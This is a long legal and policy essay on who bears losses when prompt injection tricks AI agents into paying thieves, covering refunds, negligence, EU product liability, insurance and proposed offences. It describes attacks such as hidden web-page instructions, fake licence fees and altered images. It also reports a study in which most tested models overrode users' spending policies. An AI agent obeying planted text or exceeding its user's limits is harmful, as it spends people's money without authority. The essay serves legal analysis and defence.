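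Thieves have already tried to get agents to pay them, though it is hard to tell what they gained. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a fake $3 licence fee aimed at agents. A public ledger shows payments into the wallet that collected the fee, but not why anyone made them. A household that lost money this way would have little chance of a refund, because no bank is involved when an agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet that its owner controls.

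Spending limits offer some protection, depending on who enforces them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed the user's own policies to raise a spending cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The new EU regulation will let customers set a limit that the bank enforces. If someone raises the limit remotely, the bank must notify the customer at once, and the increase will take effect only after four hours unless the customer has chosen a different delay or none. A household that set its limit at $1,000 and kept the default delay would have four hours to stop its agent from sending the other $4,000.

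## When must the developer, the deployer or an insurer pay?

If the bank refuses a refund and nobody can find the thief, the household can still sue the companies that supplied its agent. It could rely on its contract with the deployer, on negligence, or on product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Negligence and product liability work better for injuries than for lost money. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a different kind of claim, a suit against OpenAI over attacks by the company's own agents.

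### Who owes the household any care?

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, conduct that fell below the required standard, and a foreseeable loss caused by that conduct. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published a statement on how English law would apply these rules to AI. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), does not bind courts.

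According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the statement, the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. The maker of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because it cannot foresee every use. A company that sells a shopping agent knows that the agent will spend money, so it could hardly argue that it did not foresee that use, even if it also built the model.

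The type of loss causes more difficulty, because English and American courts seldom let strangers sue in negligence for purely financial loss. They make an exception when the defendant has taken on responsibility for the claimant's affairs. A deployer that agrees to shop for a household has arguably done so, but a separate developer with no contract with the household probably has not. German negligence law has a similar limit, while French law allows such claims more readily.

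The household cannot avoid these problems by comparing its agent to a careless employee. Employers must pay for their employees' wrongs, but Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that this rule does not extend to an AI tool, which is not a person. So the household has to identify something the company itself did badly.

Someone who never chose the agent may have a better claim than someone who did. Suppose a solicitor's AI agent sends a client's house deposit to a thief. The solicitor owes the client reasonable care whatever tools the firm uses, and the taskforce thinks that failing to test an AI system or oversee its output is likely to be negligent. The supplier's terms may then rule out any claim by the solicitor against the supplier. A&O Shearman calls businesses in this position the "squeezed middle".

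### Reasonable care against an unsolved weakness

Developers have known about prompt injection for years, and none can promise to stop it. Millendorf (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, considers it unclear whether a failure to test for it would count as negligence, a product defect, or neither until legislators act. A court could ask which partial protections a careful supplier would have added, such as a spending limit, a check on the payee's name, or a request for confirmation, but it could not reasonably require the supplier to prevent every attack.

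American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

Suppose that one purchase in 1,000 takes an agent to a poisoned page, and that the agent then pays the thief $5,000 in 0.21% of cases, which is Astra's average failure rate in OpenAI's indirect tests. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.0021 × $5,000, or about one cent per purchase. If confirming a purchase takes the user ten seconds, that time is worth about four cents at $15 an hour. On these figures, the formula would not require the agent to ask for confirmation every time.

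But a thief usually needs the agent to pay an account it has never paid before. If one purchase in 20 goes to a new account, and all the thefts occur in those purchases, the expected loss on each of them is about 21 cents. Asking for confirmation of those purchases is well worth four cents. The share of poisoned pages is a guess, and a higher share would justify more precautions. The calculation still suggests that courts should examine particular safeguards, because a supplier can have a low overall failure rate and still have left out a cheap precaution.

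The taskforce also suggests that a developer that issues updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty. This could apply to companies that keep retraining their agents against new attacks. A&O Shearman notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive not to update, but thinks the risk of liability for failing to update will outweigh it.

### The Guess case

The closest American precedent for a duty to defend against hostile input is a 2003 case against the clothing retailer Guess. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint over the company's website, where a visitor had used SQL injection in February 2002 to read customers' credit card numbers.

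The FTC's *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc. and Guess.com, Inc* (2003) alleged that the company's site had been vulnerable to attack since at least October 2000. Security experts had been warning about such attacks since 1997, and at least one organisation had offered free protection since 1998. The FTC said Guess had failed to test its site for weaknesses or take reasonable steps to keep visitors out of sensitive records.

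The charges against Guess were about broken promises, so they don't give a household's lawyer proof that a business must protect its customers from malicious text. Guess had told customers that it kept their details in an unreadable, encrypted form "at all times" and had security measures in place. The FTC alleged that both statements were false or misleading. It took the same approach to the pet shop chain Petco, announcing that it "will hold companies to their word".

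Guess also settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2003), the company had to run a written security programme, test its safeguards and have an independent expert assess them. The order provided no compensation for customers, and private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

The FTC later brought cases that did not depend on a broken promise. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could treat poor security as an unfair practice in itself. That makes the Guess complaint more useful as a guide to what regulators consider careless. However, the weakness in that complaint had a simple, publicly known fix, which prompt injection lacks. The comparison with Guess is strongest against a deployer that omitted an equally simple measure, such as checking a new account number,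 or that advertised its agent as immune to hidden instructions.

### Does the thief's crime excuse the supplier?

A supplier will argue that the thief caused the loss. Courts often hold that a criminal's free decision breaks the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compared an AI company to a knife manufacturer, which does not normally have to pay when a criminal stabs somebody. The AI company is likewise unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or the company should have prevented the misuse.

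By contrast, the taskforce considers the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Prompt injection combines the two situations, since a criminal writes the text and the agent decides to pay.

*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) is a better comparison for a hijacked shopping agent than a knife used in a crime. The knife works as its maker intended, but an agent that pays a thief has failed its user. In *Stansbie*, a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he fetched wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because his duty was to guard against exactly that event. American law has a similar rule for cases where the risk of a crime is what makes the defendant's conduct careless.

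When the user enters the malicious prompt, *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that the prompt can become the legal cause of the harm, but argues that a developer that made its tool easy to exploit may still share liability. The household did nothing malicious, so its case is stronger.

The claimant must still prove that the missing safeguard would have stopped the payment. As in a deceit claim, replaying the task could show this, and the taskforce expects English courts to accept such experiments. If the deployer kept no records, a court may draw inferences against it. *Acting with AI* (2026) likewise argues that missing evidence can count against a developer or deployer that controlled the logs.

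The supplier may also blame the household, for instance for switching off confirmations. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users often cannot foresee an agent's decisions beyond a task's obvious steps, which makes carelessness hard to prove. A household found 60% at fault would recover $2,000 of its $5,000 in some American states, and nothing in those that bar claimants who are mostly at fault.

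Jurors may take such rules into account. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries in states with this bar were less likely to assign victims more than half the blame. Differences between the states' cases might explain some of that.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* does not require a claimant to prove carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

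The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Developers count as manufacturers, and so do businesses that sell an agent under their own brand. If a defective model makes the finished agent defective, the household can claim against the makers of both.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity weakness can make it defective. A warning that agents sometimes obey hidden text would not by itself make a defective agent safe. The directive allows a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, but only if nobody could have discovered the defect. Developers discovered prompt injection long ago, so they cannot use this defence merely because they have not found a way to prevent it. They would do better to argue that the public is not entitled to expect perfect resistance. A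 newer model that resists more attacks does not by itself make an older one defective.

Under Article 13, a third party's act, such as the thief's crime, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The introductory notes give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Claimants with a plausible case can demand evidence from the manufacturer, and a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds it. The manufacturer cannot use contract terms to exclude any of this liability.

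These rules otherwise fit the household's case well, but they do not cover its loss. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its introductory notes say that "pure economic loss" should not by itself lead to liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about money that an agent loses. If the agent instead obeyed a hidden order to delete the family's photographs, the supplier might have to pay for recovering them, though probably not if the family could restore them from a backup for free.

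A household could try to get around the limit by relying on the directive's coverage of all material losses that result from corrupted data. Suppose the thief's text makes the agent overwrite the seller's account number in the family's saved contacts, and the agent later pays $5,000 to the new number. The household could argue that the loss resulted from the corrupted entry. A court might well reject that argument, because almost any payment fraud involves a wrong entry somewhere, and accepting it would leave little of the exclusion.

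Claimants have no easier route under British or American law. The UK's strict liability rules generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing them. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* describes how American courts have begun to treat some software as a product. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a claimant might argue that an agent was defectively designed because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. But American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss.

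The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in ordinary compensation claims. It could have helped claimants recover financial losses in countries whose law covers them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

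### What the supplier's terms say

The household's contract with the deployer is the most natural basis for recovering money, but the deployer wrote it. *Update 46 who is actually accountable*, from the newsletter secureagentics, argues that AI providers sell technology with known flaws and then disclaim liability for them. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A household paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of its $5,000 under such a term.

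JPMorgan warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from the other two banks. Despite such warnings, customers keep any right to a refund that payment law guarantees.

Whether a supplier's cap binds a consumer depends on the country. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide services with reasonable care and skill and cannot exclude that duty. It can limit compensation to the price of the service only if the term is fair. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind consumers if it creates a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. A $240 cap on an agent advertised as able to spend thousands looks vulnerable under both tests, especially if the supplier placed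 it deep in a long document. But a court might accept a cap that the supplier explained clearly and paired with a low price.

American courts are more willing to enforce these caps. They make exceptions for unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms, and many states do not let companies limit liability for gross negligence. Many consumer contracts also require private arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group. Few lawyers would take a single $5,000 claim against a large company, so a ban on group suits can matter more than the cap.

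### How courts read "computer fraud" insurance

A business whose AI agent has paid a thief may be able to claim on its crime insurance. Many policies cover "computer fraud", and American courts have had to decide whether that includes tricking a person or a system into making the payment.

Universal American, a health insurer, let medical providers submit claims directly to its computers, which paid most of them automatically. The company lost more than $18 million on claims for treatment that nobody had received. Its insurance policy covered losses from the "fraudulent entry" of data. In 2015 New York's highest court held that this meant entry by hackers, not false information from authorized users. An insurer could similarly argue that such a policy doesn't cover losses caused by a false notice that a shopping agent read on a page it was free to visit.

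Two federal appeals courts favoured policyholders in July 2018. In one case, an employee of Medidata, a software company, had helped to send about $4.8 million to thieves after receiving emails containing code that made the company's email system display its president's name and picture. The Second Circuit held that the thieves had fraudulently entered data into that system, which distinguished the case from *Universal American*. A forged message that an AI agent mistakes for one from its user would be similar.

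American Tooling, a manufacturer in Michigan, paid about $834,000 to a thief who posed as a Chinese supplier and emailed new bank details. Its insurance policy defined computer fraud as using any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. The Sixth Circuit held that the policy covered the loss, although nobody had hacked the company's computers and staff had taken several steps between reading the emails and paying. The false notice to the shopping agent is almost the same trick, and an insurer disputing the claim would have fewer human steps to point to.

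Insurers can still argue that a loss was not "direct", even when only a machine was fooled. In another 2018 case, callers exploited an error in InComm's automated telephone system to redeem the same prepaid credits repeatedly, costing the company more than $11 million. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that the callers had used a computer, but denied cover because the money had stayed in an account, within InComm's control, until the callers spent it.

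A planted instruction might count as fraud under an insurance policy even if prosecutors could not prove criminal fraud, because courts give the words of a policy their ordinary meaning and usually resolve ambiguity against the insurer. Many insurers now sell separate cover for "social engineering", often with a lower limit. That cover typically requires that an employee was deceived, and an AI agent is not an employee. A business that replaces its accounts clerk with an agent could therefore lose cover without noticing.

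New AI exclusions affect other policies more. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover other people's claims for injury or property damage, so the exclusions matter little when money is stolen. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability. It excludes any claim based on the use of AI, which could leave a deployer uninsured when the household sues. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* quotes a specialist who doubts that exclusions will follow the same course as in cyber insurance, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

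An insurer that pays for a loss can usually take over its customer's claim against the supplier. Insurers may therefore bring some of the first important cases, since they can afford to sue over losses that a household would have to accept.

### Should the loss fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party can then choose whichever costs less, prevention or compensation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar argument from scholars who want developers to pay so that they have a financial reason to design safer products.

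For prompt injection, this argument usually favours the household, which cannot see hidden text or retrain a model, while a supplier can protect every customer at once. It is harder to choose between the developer and the deployer. The deployer is probably best placed to stop a false notice, because it can check account numbers before the agent pays. Only the developer can make the model less sensitive to altered pixels. A rule that always made one of them pay would give the other too little reason to act.

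Households can take precautions too, such as setting a low spending limit, and full compensation might make them less careful. But the deployer chooses the default settings, and most people keep them. A rule could also give households a reason to be careful by leaving them with a small share of the loss, as many payment rules do.

A more serious objection is that nobody can fully prevent these attacks. For attacks that suppliers can't prevent, liability works as compulsory insurance, and suppliers pass the cost on to all their customers. Few customers would notice an extra cent per purchase. But many losses may occur at once, because many agents run on the same model and some attacks work on several models. If a new attack made 5% of a million agents pay $5,000 each in one day, the losses would total $250 million. A large developer might survive that, but a small deployer would not, and its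 customers would then have nobody to sue.

*Acting with AI* argues against relying on strict liability alone. It would reserve strict or product liability for agents that serve as simple tools, and in other cases examine how the human and the system shared control. It concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is unavailable. This matters for small thefts, where reconstructing what the agent did could cost more than the $5,000.

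The argument for making suppliers pay is also stronger when an agent harms outsiders than when it harms people who chose to rely on it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats these two groups separately. A household can, in principle, pay more for an agent that comes with a guarantee. The solicitor's client never had that choice, and may not have known that an agent was handling the money.

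## Which change in the law would fit AI agents best?

If legislators want a new crime to protect the household, a narrow offence of manipulating automated systems would fit AI agents better than extending fraud law to instructions or widening the definition of hacking. It can cover a thief who uses hidden text or an altered photograph, while sparing most people who have good reasons to confuse a machine. It would do little to get the household's $5,000 back, because that depends on payment and civil rules. Legislators could instead leave criminal law alone and improve the rules on refunds and compensation.

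Many people who are not thieves try to influence software. A job applicant may add a line in white type telling a screening program to rank the application first. A website owner may post text telling AI systems to stop copying the site. An artist may invisibly alter pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. A customer may haggle with a shop's chatbot, and a security researcher may attack an agent to find out whether it obeys strangers. The table shows whether each would commit a crime under the three criminal options, and what would happen if legislators created no new crime.

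| Conduct | Fraud law covers instructions | Separate offence (requires gain and loss) | Wider definition of hacking | No new crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft by hidden text | Yes | Yes | Probably, but may need intent to defraud | Existing offences apply; a refund is possible |
| Applicant's hidden line | Yes, if dishonest | Probably not: no property lost | Possibly | Employer can reject the application |
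| Site owner's text against scrapers | No: not dishonest | No: no unlawful gain | Usually not: obtains nothing | No change |
| Artist's altered pictures | No: no instruction | No: no unlawful gain | Usually not: obtains nothing | No change |
| Haggling with a chatbot | Possibly, even for asking for a discount | Only if a trick costs the seller money | Probably, if the law protects the shop's aims | Seller can refuse an absurd bargain |
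| Researcher's test | Rarely: no intended gain or loss | No, if nothing of value changes hands | Probably, without the owner's consent | Existing risks remain |

### Treating an instruction as a lie

Section 2(5) of the English Fraud Act covers statements that people submit to machines. Parliament could add that anyone who instructs a machine implies that they are entitled to do so. The thief's bare order to pay would then be a false representation, and the rest of the offence would still apply.

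People often give machines instructions without claiming any authority. "Give me 10% off" is an instruction, and a shop puts a chatbot on its website to receive messages like that. Under such a clause, however, the customer would have made a false claim of authority, and whether haggling counted as fraud would depend only on whether the jury thought it dishonest. The job applicant would be at greater risk of conviction, because a jury might well think a hidden line dishonest and the applicant hopes to earn wages by it. The maximum sentence is ten years, although an employer can deal with the conduct by discarding the application.

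The clause would also not cover the altered photograph, which contains no instruction. New South Wales avoids that problem by defining deception to include conduct that makes a machine respond in an unauthorised way. But "deception" is then only a label for manipulation, and an offence of manipulation would be clearer. The Law Commission made a similar objection in 2002, when it said that extending deception to machines was artificial.

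### A separate offence of manipulation

Article 8 of the Budapest Convention and Austria's data-processing offence are the best models for a separate offence. Both require a loss to someone else and an intention to make an unlawful gain.

A legislature should keep both requirements. If it punished manipulation intended either to make a gain or to cause a loss, it would threaten an artist who wants a developer's model to perform worse, or a site owner who sends a scraper through thousands of junk pages to run up its operator's computing bill. Neither seeks an unlawful gain. The job applicant does seek a gain, but an employer who pays wages and gets work in return has not obviously lost any property.

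Calo and colleagues give an example that tests these requirements. A start-up trains a model to judge who is creditworthy, and invites internet users to rate examples of behaviour as risky or cautious. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and later defaults. Calo and colleagues think American hacking law might or might not cover this, because the teenagers could be seen as planting a hidden weakness in the model or as following badly designed rules. Under the narrow offence, the court would ask whether the borrower had poisoned the model to get a loan without meaning to repay it. Friends who only wanted to make the model look silly would not be guilty.

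The words "without right" would still make haggling a difficult case. A customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions, and receives a $900 oven for $450, gains at the shop's expense. But the shop can read the conversation and usually refuse to deliver, so a prosecution seems excessive. A legislature could exclude such cases by requiring the offender to have hidden the manipulation from the system's owner. This would cover white text and altered pixels, but not a message typed into the shop's own chat window. A thief who posted a visible order to AI agents, and hoped that nobody would look, might then escape prosecution. That gap seems tolerable, since moderators and security firms can find visible orders more easily than hidden ones.

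A new offence should also state that it makes no difference whether the same conduct would have deceived a human. This would rule out the German courts' comparison with a hypothetical clerk, who would ignore a bare order in a web page.

Even a well-drafted offence of this kind would miss non-financial harm. In another of Calo and colleagues' examples, an abusive man buys a television advertisement in the area where he thinks his former partner lives. The advertisement contains a sound that means nothing to people but makes the partner's voice assistant publish the partner's location. He makes no money and the partner loses none, so prosecutors would have to rely on laws against hacking or stalking.

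### A wider definition of hacking

Khanna proposes amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that "exceeds authorized access" includes cases where a system is "compelled to take actions outside the scope of the user's sanctioned objectives". The amendment is meant to close the gap that *Van Buren* left when an attacker plants text but never logs in.

The word "user" fits the household's agent, whose user is the victim, but not a shop's chatbot, whose user is the customer manipulating it. Replacing "user" with "deployer" would fix the shop's case but create a problem for the household's, so the definition would have to name whoever is entitled to direct the system. It should also specify who must do the compelling and what they must intend, because a badly written page can divert an agent from its task even if the page's author didn't intend it.

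The proposal would also punish too much, because the Act's basic offence requires only that a person intentionally exceed their access and obtain information, without any dishonesty or financial loss. A chatbot's reply is information, so a customer who got it to ignore its instructions might be guilty, and so might a researcher who did the same to measure how often it works. The site owner and the artist would usually avoid guilt only because they get no information back.

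But the change might not be enough to convict the thief, who wants money rather than information. The Act's fraud offence requires an intent to defraud, so if the thief gave the agent a bare order, the prosecutor would again have to argue that someone had been deceived.

The Act also punishes attempts, which could widen the offence much further. Calo and colleagues ask whether a person who wears make-up designed to confuse face recognition attempts an offence at every camera they pass. They also ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign to fool driverless cars attempts to attack every car on the road, including those with human drivers. Putting a prompt injection on a public page raises the same question about every agent that might read it. Calo and colleagues recommend clarifying the Act to limit prosecutors' discretion, while Khanna's amendment would expand that discretion.

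### Relying on civil and payment rules

Khanna would combine the amendment with a civil duty on deployers to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection, and with stricter oversight of agents that can change data or run commands in high-risk industries. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat poor resistance to known tricks as an unfair business practice. They admit that a wide definition of hacking puts researchers at risk, while a narrow one might let companies neglect their defences. They answer that a regulator can demand better defences without deciding that tricking a machine is hacking.

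The UK is considering changes of this kind. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation, running until 14 January, on extending the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to software and AI systems (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The government's budget of 28 October also promised a consultation next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin reports that it is not yet clear whether ministers mean compensation claims, legal duties on suppliers, or both. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has argued that such measures would stifle innovation. In the United States, similar proposals stalled for years because nobody could agree on the standard of care.

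Extending the UK's reimbursement scheme to payments by manipulated agents would help the household more than classifying AI as a product, which would not by itself help with a purely financial loss. The household would get most of its money back without anyone having to catch the thief or decide whether a machine can be deceived. The change would not affect the applicant, the artist or the others.

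Refund rules protect the victim, but they let the thief keep the money and do not deter theft. If the attack was a bare order or an altered photograph, prosecutors in some countries may have no good charge even when they know who did it. There is therefore a good case for adopting the narrow offence as well.

### What law reformers have proposed

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) does not recommend any reform. It is concerned with "liability gaps", in which AI causes harm and no person is legally responsible. In one example, a company uses AI to write to investors, and the software learns that false statements win more business. No employee reads the messages. The relevant offence requires the company to have known that a statement was false or to have been reckless about it, so there may be nobody to convict. Prompt injection is the reverse, because a human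 writes the false statement and the software receives it.

The Law Commission also points out that a gap does not always need filling, because the law leaves plenty of harm by humans unpunished and uncompensated. It would ask whether the gap is unsatisfactory, given the purposes of civil and criminal liability. That test is useful for judging the options above. A thief who writes "pay this account" has done much the same wrong as one who lies about the seller's bank details, so punishing only the liar is hard to justify. An employer that receives a dishonest application has much less need of a new crime.

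The paper ends by raising the more radical idea of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. This would let courts hold an AI system liable, but would not show that anyone had deceived it. Companies have long been legal persons, yet when someone lies to one, courts still look for a human whose mind the lie affected, or for a system that somebody designed to rely on the information it was given.

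Parliament has also been considering AI in the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which places duties on companies that run important services. The bill's amendment paper shows that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of digital services. This was a probing amendment, which members use to make the government explain its position. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own amendment on 19 October 2026 to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Both amendments deal with the security of AI services rather than with punishing people who manipulate them.

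### Researchers do what thieves do

Researchers who test an agent plant the same false notices, forged messages and hidden instructions that a thief would, to measure how often they work. Any law that punishes these methods therefore puts the researchers at risk of punishment too.

Xiao and colleagues encountered the problem while planning a test of commercial age-verification systems, in which participants would put on simple disguises and use various identity cards. With help from a legal clinic, they designed the study to avoid unauthorised access to anyone's computer. But they realised that fraud law was the bigger obstacle, because they would still be showing the systems false data.

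They then reviewed computer science research and found the same problem in many kinds of study. Researchers send emails from forged addresses, run fake social media accounts, pose as advertisers to look for discrimination, and give AI models prompts written as if by someone else. People in the field had given a lot of attention to hacking and copyright law but very little to fraud.

Xiao and colleagues warn that wire fraud, which requires money or property to be at stake, may still cover research, because the US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* (1987) that confidential business information can be property. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt may therefore be at risk even without making any money. Prosecutors have charged wire fraud over research-related activity before. They charged the activist Aaron Swartz with it for bulk downloads from JSTOR, a library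 of academic articles, partly because he had changed the network addresses that identified his computer. Swartz died in 2013, before the case came to trial.

There are some arguments on the other side. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a case about undercover journalists, a federal appeals court rejected a civil fraud claim because the only scheme was to expose bad practices. Another federal court recognised a free speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting" one's identity to websites for research. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the constitution does not protect speech used to commit fraud, so researchers can't count on a free speech defence. Xiao and colleagues also fear that officials could use fraud charges against research they dislike. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened to prosecute a person who revealed that a state website was leaking private data.

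They advise researchers to get the owner's permission where possible, use no more deception than the study needs, and avoid obtaining anything of value. For example, a researcher could build a test environment that reports only whether an attack would have succeeded. This works well for an agent that a researcher can run in a laboratory, but it is harder for a company's live product, whose safeguards may exist only on the company's servers.

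### The American policy on good-faith research

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to prosecute hacking cases where the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, "good-faith security research". Xiao and colleagues think the policy helps make such research look legitimate, but they note doubts about whether it changed what prosecutors do.

The policy also covers only charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A prosecutor who declined to charge a prompt injection test as hacking could still charge it as wire fraud. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or state prosecutors from charging them. Calo and colleagues want the Act itself to exempt research into how well AI resists attack, which would be more dependable than a policy that a later administration can withdraw.

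### The planned British defence

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for researchers, and supporters have tried to add one through several bills since 2024. In February 2026, MPs debated two proposals during the committee stage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then withdrew them after a minister gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. One proposal, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, would only have required the government to review, within twelve months, a defence for people "undertaking ethical vulnerability research".

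The House of Lords discussed the subject again on 4 March, in a debate on the Crime and Policing Bill. One objection was that a defence could create a "perverse incentive that allows those people with malevolent intent to get off" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). In May the government announced it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill. That bill was still forthcoming when peers raised the matter again in the summer, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*.

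The defence may be very narrow. People briefed on the plans told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that it would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they identified a weakness. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce.

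These conditions would exclude nearly all useful research on prompt injection. Scanning can show that a company runs an agent, but researchers have to plant an instruction to find out whether the agent follows it. The same attack can also work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a researcher who stopped at the first success could not tell whether it works once in two tries or once in a thousand. The most effective testers are now automated, like OpenAI's GPT-Red, and The Record reports that the plans do not specify whether an AI system's work would count as the researcher's own. A defence to hacking charges would also not protect researchers from fraud charges.

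The government fears that a broad defence would give criminals an excuse. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and none has reported trouble convicting cybercriminals as a result. The fear is reasonable if a defendant only has to claim a good motive, but a legislature can make the defence depend on what the researcher did.

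Xiao and colleagues' ethical guidelines would be a good starting point for an exemption. They allow deception in research if less deceptive methods would not work, the study is valuable enough to justify it, and bystanders suffer little or no harm. A legislature could also require the researcher to return anything of value and report the weakness to the owner, and could apply the exemption to both fraud and hacking. A researcher who made a live agent send one dollar to a test account, returned it and told the company could meet these conditions without accreditation. Matthew Elliott said he was auditing a Connecticut court, but he could not meet them because he hid text asking for help in winning his own case.
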